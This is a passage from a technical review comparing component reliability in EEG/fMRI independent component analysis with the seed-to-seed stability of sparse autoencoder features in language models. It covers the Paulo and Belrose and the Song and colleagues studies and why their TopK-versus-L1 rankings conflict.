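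To match components, the researchers pair the two with the most similar scalp patterns, set them aside and repeat. They prefer this to the Hungarian algorithm, which can break up an excellent match to avoid a very poor one elsewhere. Suppose A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.6 with B2, while A2 has 0.6 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.2, and loses the match at 0.9. This matters when many components have no true counterpart, as with many SAE features.

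A pair must also agree in both scalp pattern and activity over time. Groppe and colleagues show why with Icasso clusters from one participant. A cluster of blink components had a consistent scalp pattern but inconsistent activity, while a cluster that mostly captured noise at one electrode had the opposite problem.

The researchers also needed a chance baseline, but the obvious method, scrambling the components, failed. They took 64 components from a single run, none of which should match each other, and compared each of the 2,016 pairs with 4,000 scrambled versions of itself. About 6% of the pairs were more similar than all their scrambled versions, when the expected rate by chance was about 1 in 4,001. Scrambling destroys the smooth structure that all scalp patterns share, so unrelated components look like matches by comparison.

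Groppe and colleagues used the similarities of all possible pairs of components from two different runs as the baseline. With n components per run, at most n of the n² pairs can be true matches, so true matches have little effect on the baseline. A pair passes if it falls in a region that holds the most similar 1/n of all pairs. The actual false positive rate is higher than 1/n, because the procedure first picks the pairs with the best-matching scalp patterns and then tests them. Groppe and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the actual rate.

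The first participant had 33 reliable components out of 64. To find out how much they lost by using only half the data, Groppe and colleagues also ran 1,000 bootstrap analyses for each of 16 people. When they scored both methods by median similarity, they found an average of 45 reliable components per person with the bootstrap and 44 with split halves, which was not a significant difference. For these data, the two extra runs needed for split halves were about as informative as the 1,000 bootstrap runs, although the researchers expect the bootstrap to do better on small or noisy datasets.

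### More data and a different mean

A threshold that adapts to the data could in principle pass many components even when the data are too few. Groppe and colleagues tested this by cutting four datasets down, two of them to 25% of their size and two to 2%. The number of reliable components fell with the amount of data, and the percentage was roughly linear in the logarithm of

time points / channels²

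Each doubling of the data therefore added about the same number of percentage points. At 20 time points per squared channel, a minimum that other researchers had suggested, a moderate percentage of the components were reliable, and raising that percentage much further took far more data. Because the number of channels is squared, large electrode caps need much longer recordings. An hour of EEG at 250 samples per second gives 220 time points per squared channel with 64 channels, but only 14 with 256.

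For one participant, only 9 of 30 components were reliable, compared with an average of 20 for the other seven people in the experiment, even though the recording had 472 time points per squared channel. Removing outlying trials did not help, and neither did using another ICA algorithm. The cause was a routine step before ICA, in which the researchers subtracted from each one-second stretch of EEG its average over the 100 milliseconds before the stimulus. When they subtracted the average of the whole stretch instead, 25 components were reliable.

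Subtracting the mean of the whole stretch of data, instead of the average of a short window, helped in all 48 datasets from the four experiments and raised the number of reliable components by more than 26% on average. Groppe and colleagues do not know why. Subtracting the mean of the whole stretch removes some slow drift, which may be hard for ICA to separate. The average of a short window is also noisy, so subtracting it may add variation that hides the sources.

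For the puzzling participant, many of the same components appeared in the full recording under both preprocessing methods, and only three of the original 30 had no convincing counterpart after the change. Many components that first failed the test could therefore be found even before the preprocessing changed. A low reliability score can result from the preprocessing, so a researcher who immediately discarded the unreliable components would have lost good ones.

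### Adding a second measure

Groppe and colleagues describe reliability as necessary but not sufficient for a good ICA result, and two other methods combine it with a separate measure. RELICA, which Artoni and colleagues used on EEG, bootstraps the trials of one person's recording and scores each cluster by Icasso's quality index and by dipolarity. They required an index of at least 0.95 and a dipolarity of at least 85%. On average, only 15 of the 71 clusters per person met both criteria. The two measures were only loosely related (R² = 0.25), so one can't replace the other. The median index also varied greatly with recording quality, from 0.95 for the best recording to 0.26 for the worst, which an earlier study had excluded for its poor quality. Artoni and colleagues suggest checking some unstable components across people before discarding them, particularly those with a consistently high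 dipolarity.

Strother and colleagues introduced NPAIRS in *The Quantitative Evaluation of Functional Neuroimaging Experiments* (2002) to compare whole methods of analysis, rather than single components, by their reproducibility and prediction accuracy. *Optimizing Preprocessing and Analysis Pipelines for Single-Subject fMRI* describes how it works on one person's scans. Researchers analyse two halves of the data separately and get a brain map from each. Reproducibility is the correlation between the two maps. To measure prediction accuracy, they use the results from one half to predict the brain state during each scan in the other, such as which task the person was doing. They then swap the halves and average the accuracy.

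Plotting reproducibility against prediction accuracy can reveal a method whose maps are stable but predict the brain state no better than chance. Strother and colleagues applied NPAIRS to 12 sets of brain scans made with positron emission tomography (PET), each from eight people who performed a motor task. Reproducibility varied widely between the sets, and individual people significantly influenced it. In a group of only eight, one unusual brain can noticeably change the score.

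### From brains to network dictionaries

Comparing brain components across people is closer to comparing separately trained networks than to retraining an SAE on one network. A component that appears in only one person may be real but specific to that brain. Two SAEs trained on the same activations describe the same network, so differences between networks can't explain why Paulo and Belrose found only 30% of the features in both runs. Agreement between such runs is also weaker evidence than agreement between people, because the runs share both the network and the data.

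The split-half design is easier to apply to SAEs. A researcher could train one SAE on all the activations and one on each half, then keep the features that appear in all three. Assigning each document entirely to one half would be sensible, because neighbouring tokens share a context. Data are also easier to collect, because researchers can run more text through a network, while an EEG participant eventually gets tired. The rule that scalp pattern and activity must both match resembles Paulo and Belrose's rule that decoder directions and encoder rows must both match.

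Hyvärinen and Ramkumar's formula can't be applied unchanged to SAE features, because it assumes that the components of one run are uncorrelated and that there are no more components than dimensions. SAE features meet neither condition. The baseline from Groppe and colleagues is easier to adapt, because it requires only the similarities between all pairs of features from two dictionaries.

Even with a good baseline, features from large dictionaries can be significantly similar without being very similar. Suppose a researcher compares two dictionaries of 32,768 features each, and unrelated features point in random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small. With the corrections that Hyvärinen and Ramkumar use for new clusters, a cosine similarity of about 0.23 would be significant at the 5% level. Two features with that similarity are 77 degrees apart, and few people would call them the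 same feature. Real features are probably less evenly spread, which would raise the threshold. Even then, a significant result would show only that two features are more similar than expected by chance, not that one can replace the other in an ablation.

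## Nine sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations

Paulo and Belrose tested the hope that SAEs could list every feature in a model. That hope assumes that the network has one correct set of features and that SAE training finds it. If so, the SAE's random starting weights should not matter. The results appeared as a preprint in January 2025 and at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

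Earlier results had looked encouraging. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of the same size on GPT-2 Small and found a close counterpart for 94% of the features. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, also found that ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 Small learned similar features from different seeds, unlike one type of SAE that learns to preserve the network's output instead of reconstructing its activations. Leask and colleagues did doubt that SAEs find a complete list of features, but their reason was that larger SAEs contained features that smaller ones lacked, not that features varied with the seed.

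### The experiment and the sharing rule

The main experiment used Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. The SAEs learned to reconstruct the output of the feedforward block, or MLP, in the model's sixth layer. They were TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each. Paulo and Belrose trained them on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. Every SAE received the same tokens in the same order.

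Each feature's encoder row and decoder column start training pointing in the same direction, but training can move them apart. Paulo and Belrose therefore counted a feature as shared only if the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on its partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

The reason for choosing 0.7 appears in an earlier blog post from EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose worked. In the SAEs with 32,768 features, this threshold excluded over 99% of the features on which the two matchings disagreed. That is a good reason not to set it much lower, but the threshold probably also excludes many features on which the matchings agreed, since their average similarity was only 0.72. Without the threshold, the two matchings disagreed on more than 30% of the features in SAEs with 131,000 features. EleutherAI could not easily test larger dictionaries because the Hungarian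 algorithm already took eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory at that size.

### From two runs to nine

The first two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. EleutherAI's post had reported 53% for the same layer, dictionary size, amount of data and sharing rule. Paulo and Belrose do not explain the change, so a difference of a few percentage points between two such experiments should not be given much weight.

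They then trained seven more SAEs and compared all 36 pairs among the nine. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That is about 11,500 features per SAE, or more than 100,000 across the nine.

If every feature had a 42% chance of appearing in each new run, independently of the other runs, only about 1.3% (0.58⁸) would still have no counterpart after eight more runs. The actual figure is 35%, so some features return much more reliably than others. If 42% is typical of all the pairs, the features that returned at least once did so in about 65% of the other runs on average. An overall percentage is therefore a poor guide to how reliably a particular feature will return.

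Paulo and Belrose also fitted a curve to the share of features found in only one SAE as the number of SAEs grew from two to nine. A power law that levels off above zero fitted significantly better than one that falls to zero. They concluded that some features will never have a counterpart in another SAE. Eight data points are weak evidence for that conclusion, and it would take many more than nine SAEs to distinguish a feature that never recurs from one that recurs in 2% of runs.

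How often a feature is active explains some of the difference. The most frequently active features tended to have counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and the rarest tended to have none. A rare feature contributes little to the total reconstruction error, so training may only weakly favor one version of it. Barez and colleagues summarize the evidence by describing frequent, clear features as stable and rare ones as variable, but many features without a counterpart were active more often than features that all nine SAEs shared. Few features were dead, meaning almost never active, so dead features can't explain much of the result either.

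### What changes the overlap

Paulo and Belrose repeated the comparison with different settings.

| Change | Effect on the share of features in both runs |
|---|---|
| Larger dictionary | Lower |
| More active features per token (higher k) | Lower |
| Longer training | Higher |
| An early layer or the last layer instead of a middle one | Lower |
| ReLU or Gated SAE with an L1 penalty instead of TopK | Higher |

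The largest model, Llama 3 8B, had the lowest overlap, at 30%, with SAEs of 131,000 features. The larger dictionary probably accounts for part of this, since overlap also fell as dictionary size increased within a single model, Pythia 160M.

At the other extreme, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an SAE with only 15 features, trained on activations that represent whole sentences. The researchers trained it from five seeds and matched the features one-to-one, counting only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7. On average, 93.3% of the features matched, or 14 out of 15. High overlap is therefore possible, but 15 broad categories are far from the complete inventory an auditor would want.

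Some of the disagreement may come from stopping training too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Bright Liu studied a small network that does arithmetic with remainders. The reconstruction loss stopped improving within 20 passes through the data, but the similarity between TopK dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. It levelled off at 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries. Stopping when the reconstruction loss flattens may therefore produce a less reproducible dictionary than longer training would.

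Paulo and Belrose also used these trends to assess feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Different seeds might lead to different absorptions, and EleutherAI's post had favoured this explanation for some of the unmatched features. But earlier benchmark results indicated that absorption gets worse with longer training and with fewer active features. If absorption were the main reason features went unmatched, both changes should have reduced the overlap, but both increased it. Paulo and Belrose also found no direct evidence of absorption in their SAEs, though the available test was not designed for MLP outputs.

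The difference between SAE types may explain part of the contrast with the earlier 94%. Paulo and Belrose trained several types on GPT-2 and found more overlap with ReLU than with TopK, even at the same sparsity, although other researchers later reported the opposite about TopK. Paulo and Belrose's second explanation, that the earlier dictionaries were smaller, is less convincing. At the ratio they give, their own GPT-2 SAEs had about 28,000 features. Braun and colleagues started with 46,080, about 26,000 of which were still active in the SAE they analysed most closely, and Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features.

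The sharing rules also differed. Leask and colleagues only required a feature's nearest neighbour to have a decoder similarity above 0.7, and did not compare the encoders. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports one comparison of SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits in which 48% of the features passed a nearest-neighbour test on the decoder, but fewer than 2% passed the strict rule. The gap may be much smaller for GPT-2, but the 94% and 42% figures still measure different quantities.

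The same researchers applied the strict rule to TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia 70M. Fewer than 2% of the features were shared across seeds, even though both the model and the dictionary were smaller than in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment. Adding a penalty on large weights raised the share to about 35% of the features that survived training, but it also killed most of the features, leaving about 1,700 in one SAE. The number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit came from the smaller effective dictionary. The 30% and 42% figures are therefore specific to their training recipes, and a different recipe can give a very different result on a similar model.

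### A well-explained feature with no counterpart

Features that appear in only one run might be noise. To check this, Paulo and Belrose had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, write a short explanation of each feature from 40 examples of text that activated it. They then scored the explanations in two ways. For the detection score, the language model received the explanation and 200 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and had to identify those that did. Guessing would give a score of about 0.5. For the fuzzing score, it had to determine whether the feature was active on a highlighted token.

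The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the explanations scored above 0.8. Features that appeared in more of the SAEs scored higher on average. Most features with a poor match had low or middling scores, but a significant fraction of those found in only one SAE scored high. The following pairs come from two of the SAEs, with detection scores in brackets.

| Cosine similarity | Feature in the first SAE | Matched feature in the second SAE |
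|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country name in citations of US Supreme Court cases (0.865) | A few characters inside a longer word, often not in English (0.56) |
| 0.27 | "The" and other common words in legal language (0.91) | Punctuation or short connecting words (0.46) |
| 0.75 | Percent signs after proportions or rates (0.95) | Percent signs after numbers (0.97) |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency (0.99) |

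The feature for Supreme Court citations had a clear and fairly accurate explanation, but its assigned partner in the second SAE was almost unrelated. The example is deliberately extreme, because Paulo and Belrose selected pairs with a similarity below 0.7 that had a high score in the first SAE and a low score in the second. The table therefore shows that such features exist, but not how common they are.

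A good explanation does not imply that a feature will appear again in another SAE, because the score only measures whether a description predicts when this one feature is active. Many different ways of dividing text into features would score well. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and shape. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and would then need only one active feature per object instead of two. All 15 features are easy to explain, but no dictionary needs all of them. Two SAEs of the same size could differ similarly if one learned a feature for Supreme Court citations and the other combined a feature for abbreviations with one for legal text.

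Heap and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that SAEs can get high overall scores without recovering features that matter to the network's computation.

A feature may still be meaningful if it doesn't reappear in a second SAE. The second SAE may have missed it, or may represent the same information with several features. Leask and colleagues developed a test called stitching that could help distinguish these cases. They add a feature from the first SAE to the second and measure whether the reconstruction improves. If it does, the feature probably supplies information that the second SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the second SAE probably already represented that information, which is now counted twice.

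They used this test to compare SAEs of different sizes. For instance, an SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in an SAE with 768 had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On tokens where the "make sure" feature was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. This suggests the smaller SAE was missing something real. Applying the same test to the unmatched features of two equally large SAEs would show how many of them carry information that the other run missed.

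### A useful decomposition or a unique list?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not as a complete, universal list of what the model uses. They see feature discovery as a search for useful ways to group activations into categories, which researchers can then subdivide.

The data strongly support the negative part of this conclusion, that a single SAE of this kind does not give the unique list of features. Another run with the same data and settings gives a substantially different list. This result is not limited to one model or layer, although only the Pythia experiment used as many as nine seeds. A list that combines several runs may not be complete either, since each of the nine SAEs found thousands of features that no other run had found.

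The experiments do not rule out a unique list of features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function's many local optima, where training can get stuck, and add that TopK's abrupt cutoff may make this worse. But an algorithm can get stuck even when there is a single best solution, as Himberg and Hyvärinen pointed out for ICA. The gain from longer training suggests that optimization causes at least part of the problem. As with ICA, comparing the runs' final losses would help distinguish poor optimization from the lack of a unique solution.

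They also write that SAEs seem to "diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". The share of features that match does fall, but the number of matching features doesn't necessarily fall with it. In the Pythia experiment, 42% of 32,768 features is about 13,800. With 131,072 features, the share would have to drop below 10.5% before the number of shared features went down. Larger dictionaries may find more of the same common features while adding even more rare ones that vary from run to run. This would fit a network with a very long list of increasingly rare features. A short, fixed list fits the results less well, because larger dictionaries should eventually cover it and agree more.

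The experiments also do not show that the features are "useful". Paulo and Belrose measured overlap and how well explanations predict activity, but did not test whether the features help anyone predict or control the model. They also compared features one at a time, so they could have missed cases where two dictionaries disagree on individual directions but agree on the larger subspaces that groups of features span. Gerasimov and colleagues later investigated this possibility.

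### The shared seed in Gemma Scope

Most researchers use SAEs that others trained, so they depend on the seeds those developers chose. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the two smaller ones. They hoped the collection would help researchers find out whether features persist from one layer to the next.

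In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) matched the features of neighbouring layers one-to-one by the similarity of their weights and had a language model compare the explanations of the matched features. Matching worked poorly in the early layers but improved after about the tenth, and similar features often persisted for around five layers. From the tenth layer on, they could skip a layer, translate its features into those of the next one and lose little of the model's accuracy.

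Paulo and Belrose suspect that these good results depend on all the Gemma Scope SAEs sharing a single seed. Two SAEs of the same size on neighbouring layers would normally have started with identical weights. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, because each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The two SAEs could therefore have learned more similar features than two independent runs would have.

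This is plausible, but Paulo and Belrose did not test it. If the shared starting weights had kept the features fully aligned, feature 12 in one layer would still correspond to feature 12 in the next. Balagansky and colleagues tried pairing features by number, and the match was poor. They had to reorder the features to get good results. The shared seed therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may still have made good matches more common. The data order also varied between the SAEs, since Lieberum and colleagues allowed training runs of different speeds to use different data.

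Retraining the SAEs for a few layers with new seeds and repeating the matching would show how much of the agreement depends on their shared initialization. Until someone does this, Gemma Scope provides little evidence about stability across seeds, and finding the same feature in several of its SAEs does not count as several independent discoveries.

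## A consistency score and a disagreement about which autoencoders are stable

Paulo and Belrose found low overlap between runs and concluded that SAEs do not find a unique list of features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They measured an average similarity of about 0.80 between TopK dictionaries from different seeds, and they want researchers to report such a score for every SAE. Of the seven SAE types they tested, TopK was the most consistent and ReLU with an L1 penalty was the least, whereas Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU than with TopK.

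### The score

Song and colleagues treat two dictionaries as equivalent if they differ only in the order and scale of their features. Each direction dᵢ in one must then be a multiple of a different direction in the other:

dᵢ = λᵢ d′_π(i), with λᵢ ≠ 0

Here π is the pairing of the features and λᵢ is the change of scale. The ICA guarantee leaves the same freedom. To measure how close two dictionaries of m features come to equivalence, they use the pairwise mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), adapted from a standard score in ICA research:

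PW-MCC = (1/m) · max over π of Σᵢ |cos(dᵢ, d′_π(i))|

The PW-MCC is the average absolute cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, so the 0.62 in the earlier three-feature example is a PW-MCC. Equivalent dictionaries score 1. The score uses only decoder directions, so two features with the same direction count as identical even if they have different rules for when they are active.

On synthetic data, where the true dictionary is known, the same formula can compare a learned dictionary with the true one. Song and colleagues call this GT-MCC. If the dictionaries differ in size, the average covers only as many pairs as the smaller one has features. Below, "agreement" means PW-MCC between runs and "recovery" means GT-MCC.

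### When the data allow only one dictionary

A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can describe the same activation in several ways, but a limit on the number of active features can rule out all but one. The spark condition states when this works. For any two codes z and z′ with at most k active features each,

Dz = Dz′ implies z = z′

The difference between two such codes has at most 2k nonzero entries, so the condition holds exactly when every set of 2k directions is linearly independent. In the earlier example of east, north and north-east in a plane, it holds for k = 1 but fails for k = 2, because east plus north gives the same point as a longer step north-east. At most n directions can be independent in n dimensions, so 2k can't exceed n.

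The spark condition guarantees a unique code when the dictionary is known. An SAE must also learn the dictionary, so Song and colleagues adapt a theorem from Hillar and Sommer's *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011). Suppose a dictionary D meets the spark condition and generated the data with k active features per sample. Suppose also that a second dictionary D′ of the same size reproduces every sample exactly with at most k active features. Let C(m, k) be the number of ways to choose k features out of m. The proof goes as follows.

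1. Choose the data so that every possible set of k features in D generates k · C(m, k) samples, with strengths that are not specially related to each other.
2. Take the samples from one set S. D′ also has only C(m, k) possible sets, so at least k of these samples must use the same set S′ in D′.
3. Those k samples span the whole k-dimensional space of the directions in S. They also lie in the space spanned by the k directions in S′, so the two spaces are identical.
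4. Repeat this for every S. With k = 3, the spaces spanned by features 1, 2, 3 and by features 1, 4, 5 have only the line through feature 1 in common. A lemma about such overlaps shows that D′ must contain that line as one of its own directions. The same holds for every other feature, so D and D′ are equivalent.

There are C(m, k) sets with k · C(m, k) samples each, so the proof uses

N = k · C(m, k)²

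samples. The toy experiment in Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the preprint of the same paper, had 16 true features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active in each sample. C(16, 3) is 560, so N is 3 × 560² = 940,800. The experiment used 50,000 samples, about a nineteenth of that number, and the TopK SAE still reached a recovery of 0.97.

The larger number is sufficient but far from necessary. Hillar and Sommer also show that if the sets and strengths are drawn at random, (k + 1) · C(m, k)/β samples give a unique dictionary with probability at least 1 − β. For the toy case, a probability of 95% requires 44,800 samples, slightly fewer than Song and colleagues used. They drew the strengths from a different distribution, but this should not matter because the argument only needs strengths without special relationships. The toy data therefore almost certainly determined the dictionary.

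For a real SAE with 16,384 features and 20 active at a time, collecting even four or five samples per set would be infeasible. The random version of the theorem requires about 10⁶⁷ samples in total, while Song and colleagues trained on 5 × 10⁸ tokens.

### Why the theorem does not explain the result

The preprint claimed more than the theorem supports. After listing the conditions for uniqueness, Song and colleagues wrote, "This explains why TopK SAEs can achieve consistent features". The published abstract claims only a theoretical grounding "in the idealized setting of TopK SAEs".

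Like the ICA guarantee, the theorem does not ensure that training will find the right solution. In the toy experiment, the ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty reached a recovery of only 0.63 on the same kind of data. By a rough calculation, 16 random directions in 8 dimensions would score about 0.6 against the true dictionary, so this SAE had learned almost nothing about the true features even though the data determined them. TopK enforces the limit of k active features, which an L1 penalty does not. This may well have helped in training, but that is a guess.

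Song and colleagues try to close the gap with the round-trip property, which requires that decoding any code with k active features and encoding the result returns the same code. They prove that this implies the spark condition. The proof is correct, but an ordinary SAE can't satisfy the property exactly if k is at least 2 and the dictionary has more features than dimensions. Suppose features 1 and 2 are active. The encoder must return the right strength for feature 1 whatever the strength of feature 2, so its row for feature 1 must be at right angles to the direction of feature 2. The same must hold for every pair of features, which would make all the directions linearly independent. That is impossible with more directions than dimensions, such as 16 directions in 8 dimensions. A trained SAE can at best come close to the property on the codes that occur in its data.

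Real activations are also not exact sums of k directions. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended the theorem to noisy data and showed that, if the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered directions grows in proportion to it. They also allow the learned dictionary to be larger than the true one, but the guarantee covers fewer true features as the excess grows. A learned dictionary smaller than the true one can't meet their conditions. Nobody knows how many true features a language model has, or whether the number is well defined, so dictionary size is a serious obstacle to applying these results.

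### Too many features or too few

Song and colleagues tested the effect of dictionary size on synthetic data. When the learned and true dictionaries were the same size, agreement between runs (PW-MCC) and recovery of the true features rose together during training and ended at similar values. This is their main evidence that researchers can use PW-MCC as a substitute for recovery when the true features are unknown. Agreement and recovery matched less closely when the sizes differed.

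| True features | Learned features | Recovery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With spare capacity, the SAE learned several near-copies of the true features. Song and colleagues attribute the low agreement to each run selecting differently from many almost equally good candidates. One-to-one matching lowers agreement further, because if one run has three copies of a true feature and another run has one, two of the copies must be matched to unrelated features. Recovery is also averaged over only the 80 best-matched learned features, while agreement is averaged over all 160. The low agreement is therefore compatible with excellent features, since those 80 could agree at 0.95 if the other 80 averaged 0.59.

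With too little capacity, each run has room for only a tenth of the true features, so both scores fall and different runs can keep different features. But the gap between 0.75 and 0.60 may have little to do with the SAE. Each learned feature is compared with 800 true features but only 80 features from the other run, so a close match by chance is more likely among the true features. In a companion experiment with the same sizes and 20-dimensional activations, recovery was 0.74 and agreement was 0.62. Random directions in 20 dimensions would score roughly 0.66 and 0.53, which is nearly the same gap, and the recovery of 0.74 is only about 0.08 above that chance level.

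In language, a few concepts are very common and most are rare. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided the 800 true features into 10 groups, some much more common than others. A group that was twice as common as another received about 2.5 times as many of the 80 learned features, and its true features were recovered better. One dictionary can therefore have spare capacity for common concepts and too little for rare ones. They saw the same pattern with 400,000 true features and an SAE of 1,000, where pairs of features that were active more often tended to be more similar across runs.

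### Results on language models

For the main test, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the residual stream after layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They used 500 million tokens to train each SAE. They tried six sparsity settings for each SAE type, with three seeds per setting, and reported the setting with the highest PW-MCC. They repeated the comparison on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 features and two seeds.

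| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated (separate pathways decide whether and how strongly a feature is active) | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Two other types scored between 0.57 and 0.63. Chance is a much smaller concern here than in the toy experiments, since 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would score only about 0.14. JumpReLU's score rose from 0.49 to 0.74, a larger change than most of the differences between types, which is a reason not to treat the table as a fixed ranking.

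Features also vary widely around the average of 0.82. Song and colleagues grouped the matched feature pairs from two TopK runs on Pythia by how often the features were active.

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Mean cosine similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
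| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

The trend agrees with Paulo and Belrose's finding that the rarest features tend to have no counterpart. But few features lie at either end of the frequency range, and for the great majority the average rises only from 0.74 to 0.89. Because the standard deviations are large, frequency alone is a poor predictor of whether a particular feature will reappear.

They then checked whether similar directions also get similar explanations. GPT-4.1 explained each feature using the ten passages that activated it most strongly, then rated the similarity of the two explanations in each matched pair from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.11 averaged 1.7, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3. In one close pair, both features responded to "births" in Wikipedia category tags. In one distant pair, one feature responded to mathematical markup and the other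 to the start of code blocks in Go and Rust.

This supports using cosine similarity to detect clear matches and clear failures. The test is less informative about pairs in between, partly because each average comes from only 20 pairs. The top group also covers similarities from 0.58 to 1 and contains 83% of all pairs, so the test can't show whether pairs at 0.6 have explanations as similar as pairs at 0.95. Song and colleagues also call similar explanations only a partial sign that two features are useful in the same way.

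Song and colleagues' results do not refute Paulo and Belrose's 42%. The 17% of pairs that fell below 0.58 would fail a threshold of 0.7, as would some pairs in the top group. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to match, and they used a dictionary twice as large on a different part of the model.

### TopK or L1?

The ranking of SAE types is harder to reconcile. Three other studies found that an L1 penalty gives more stable features than TopK.

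| Study | Activations | Measure | More stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B | Average similarity | TopK |
| Paulo and Belrose | GPT-2 | Share of features above a threshold, decoder and encoder | L1 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Share of features that return in nearly every run | L1 |
| *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* | Layer 26 of a language model, on GitHub code | Share of features above a threshold | L1 |

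The studies probably don't disagree because they define a new run differently. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) compared the designs and found that Song and colleagues changed the starting weights and kept the data order fixed, as did Paulo and Belrose. Gerasimov and colleagues did the same. The choice of model may matter, since two of the studies that favour L1 used GPT-2. But *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports the same ranking for a model with more than twice as many layers as GPT-2 Small, so an oddity of GPT-2 can't fully explain the conflict.

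The way Song and colleagues chose their settings is a more serious difference. For each type, they picked the sparsity setting with the highest PW-MCC, and then they compared the types by PW-MCC. This shows how consistent each type can become within the settings they tried, but not which type is more consistent at the same number of active features, which is what Paulo and Belrose tested. On Pythia, the best settings were k = 20, the smallest of six values from 20 to 640, and an L1 penalty of 0.06, the largest of six. A stronger penalty might have raised the L1 score further. Low k also favours TopK. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of TopK features were stable across seeds at k = 64, about 56% at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256. On Gemma, however, TopK still led by 0.79 to 0.57 when the best settings were k = 80 and a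 penalty of 0.03. Both were inside the range tried, so the limits of the range can't explain that result.

Selecting settings by PW-MCC can also lead to poor reconstruction. Song and colleagues note that reconstruction always improves with a larger k or a weaker L1 penalty, so the settings they chose on Pythia must have had the worst reconstruction of the six for both types. They found no strong tradeoff between reconstruction and consistency, but they did not compare the types at equal reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues found that their L1 SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs but reconstructed activations less well, so a comparison that ignores reconstruction can make either type look better than it is.

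Song and colleagues defend using PW-MCC to choose k with another synthetic test, in which recovery was highest when k equalled the true number of active features. That test used 8 active features in 8 dimensions. Any 8 independent directions can reproduce every point in 8 dimensions exactly, so the spark condition fails and a perfect reconstruction doesn't identify the true dictionary. The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't explain the peak in recovery, and the peak is weak support for choosing k this way on a language model.

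Dead and rare features are another plausible cause, because PW-MCC includes them in the average. Song and colleagues report that the L1 SAE had more dead or rarely active features than TopK, and that its similarity scores had a peak near zero. If half of the features in the L1 dictionary were dead and matched at the chance level of 0.14, while the live half agreed at 0.80, the score would be 0.47, the value they measured on Pythia. This doesn't show that half of the features were dead, only that the low score could come from unused features instead of unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their SAEs with an additional loss that revives dead features. Song and colleagues left this loss out of their TopK SAEs. Brzozowski and Chung report that Paulo and Belrose suggested in the public review discussion that different rates of dead features may explain part of the conflict.

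Researchers can easily test this on existing SAEs by leaving out the dead features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, for example, counts a feature as alive only if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1. The features fell into two clearly separate groups, so the exact cutoff hardly affected the results. If a score covers only live features, an SAE with very few of them could still score high, so readers also need the number of live features.

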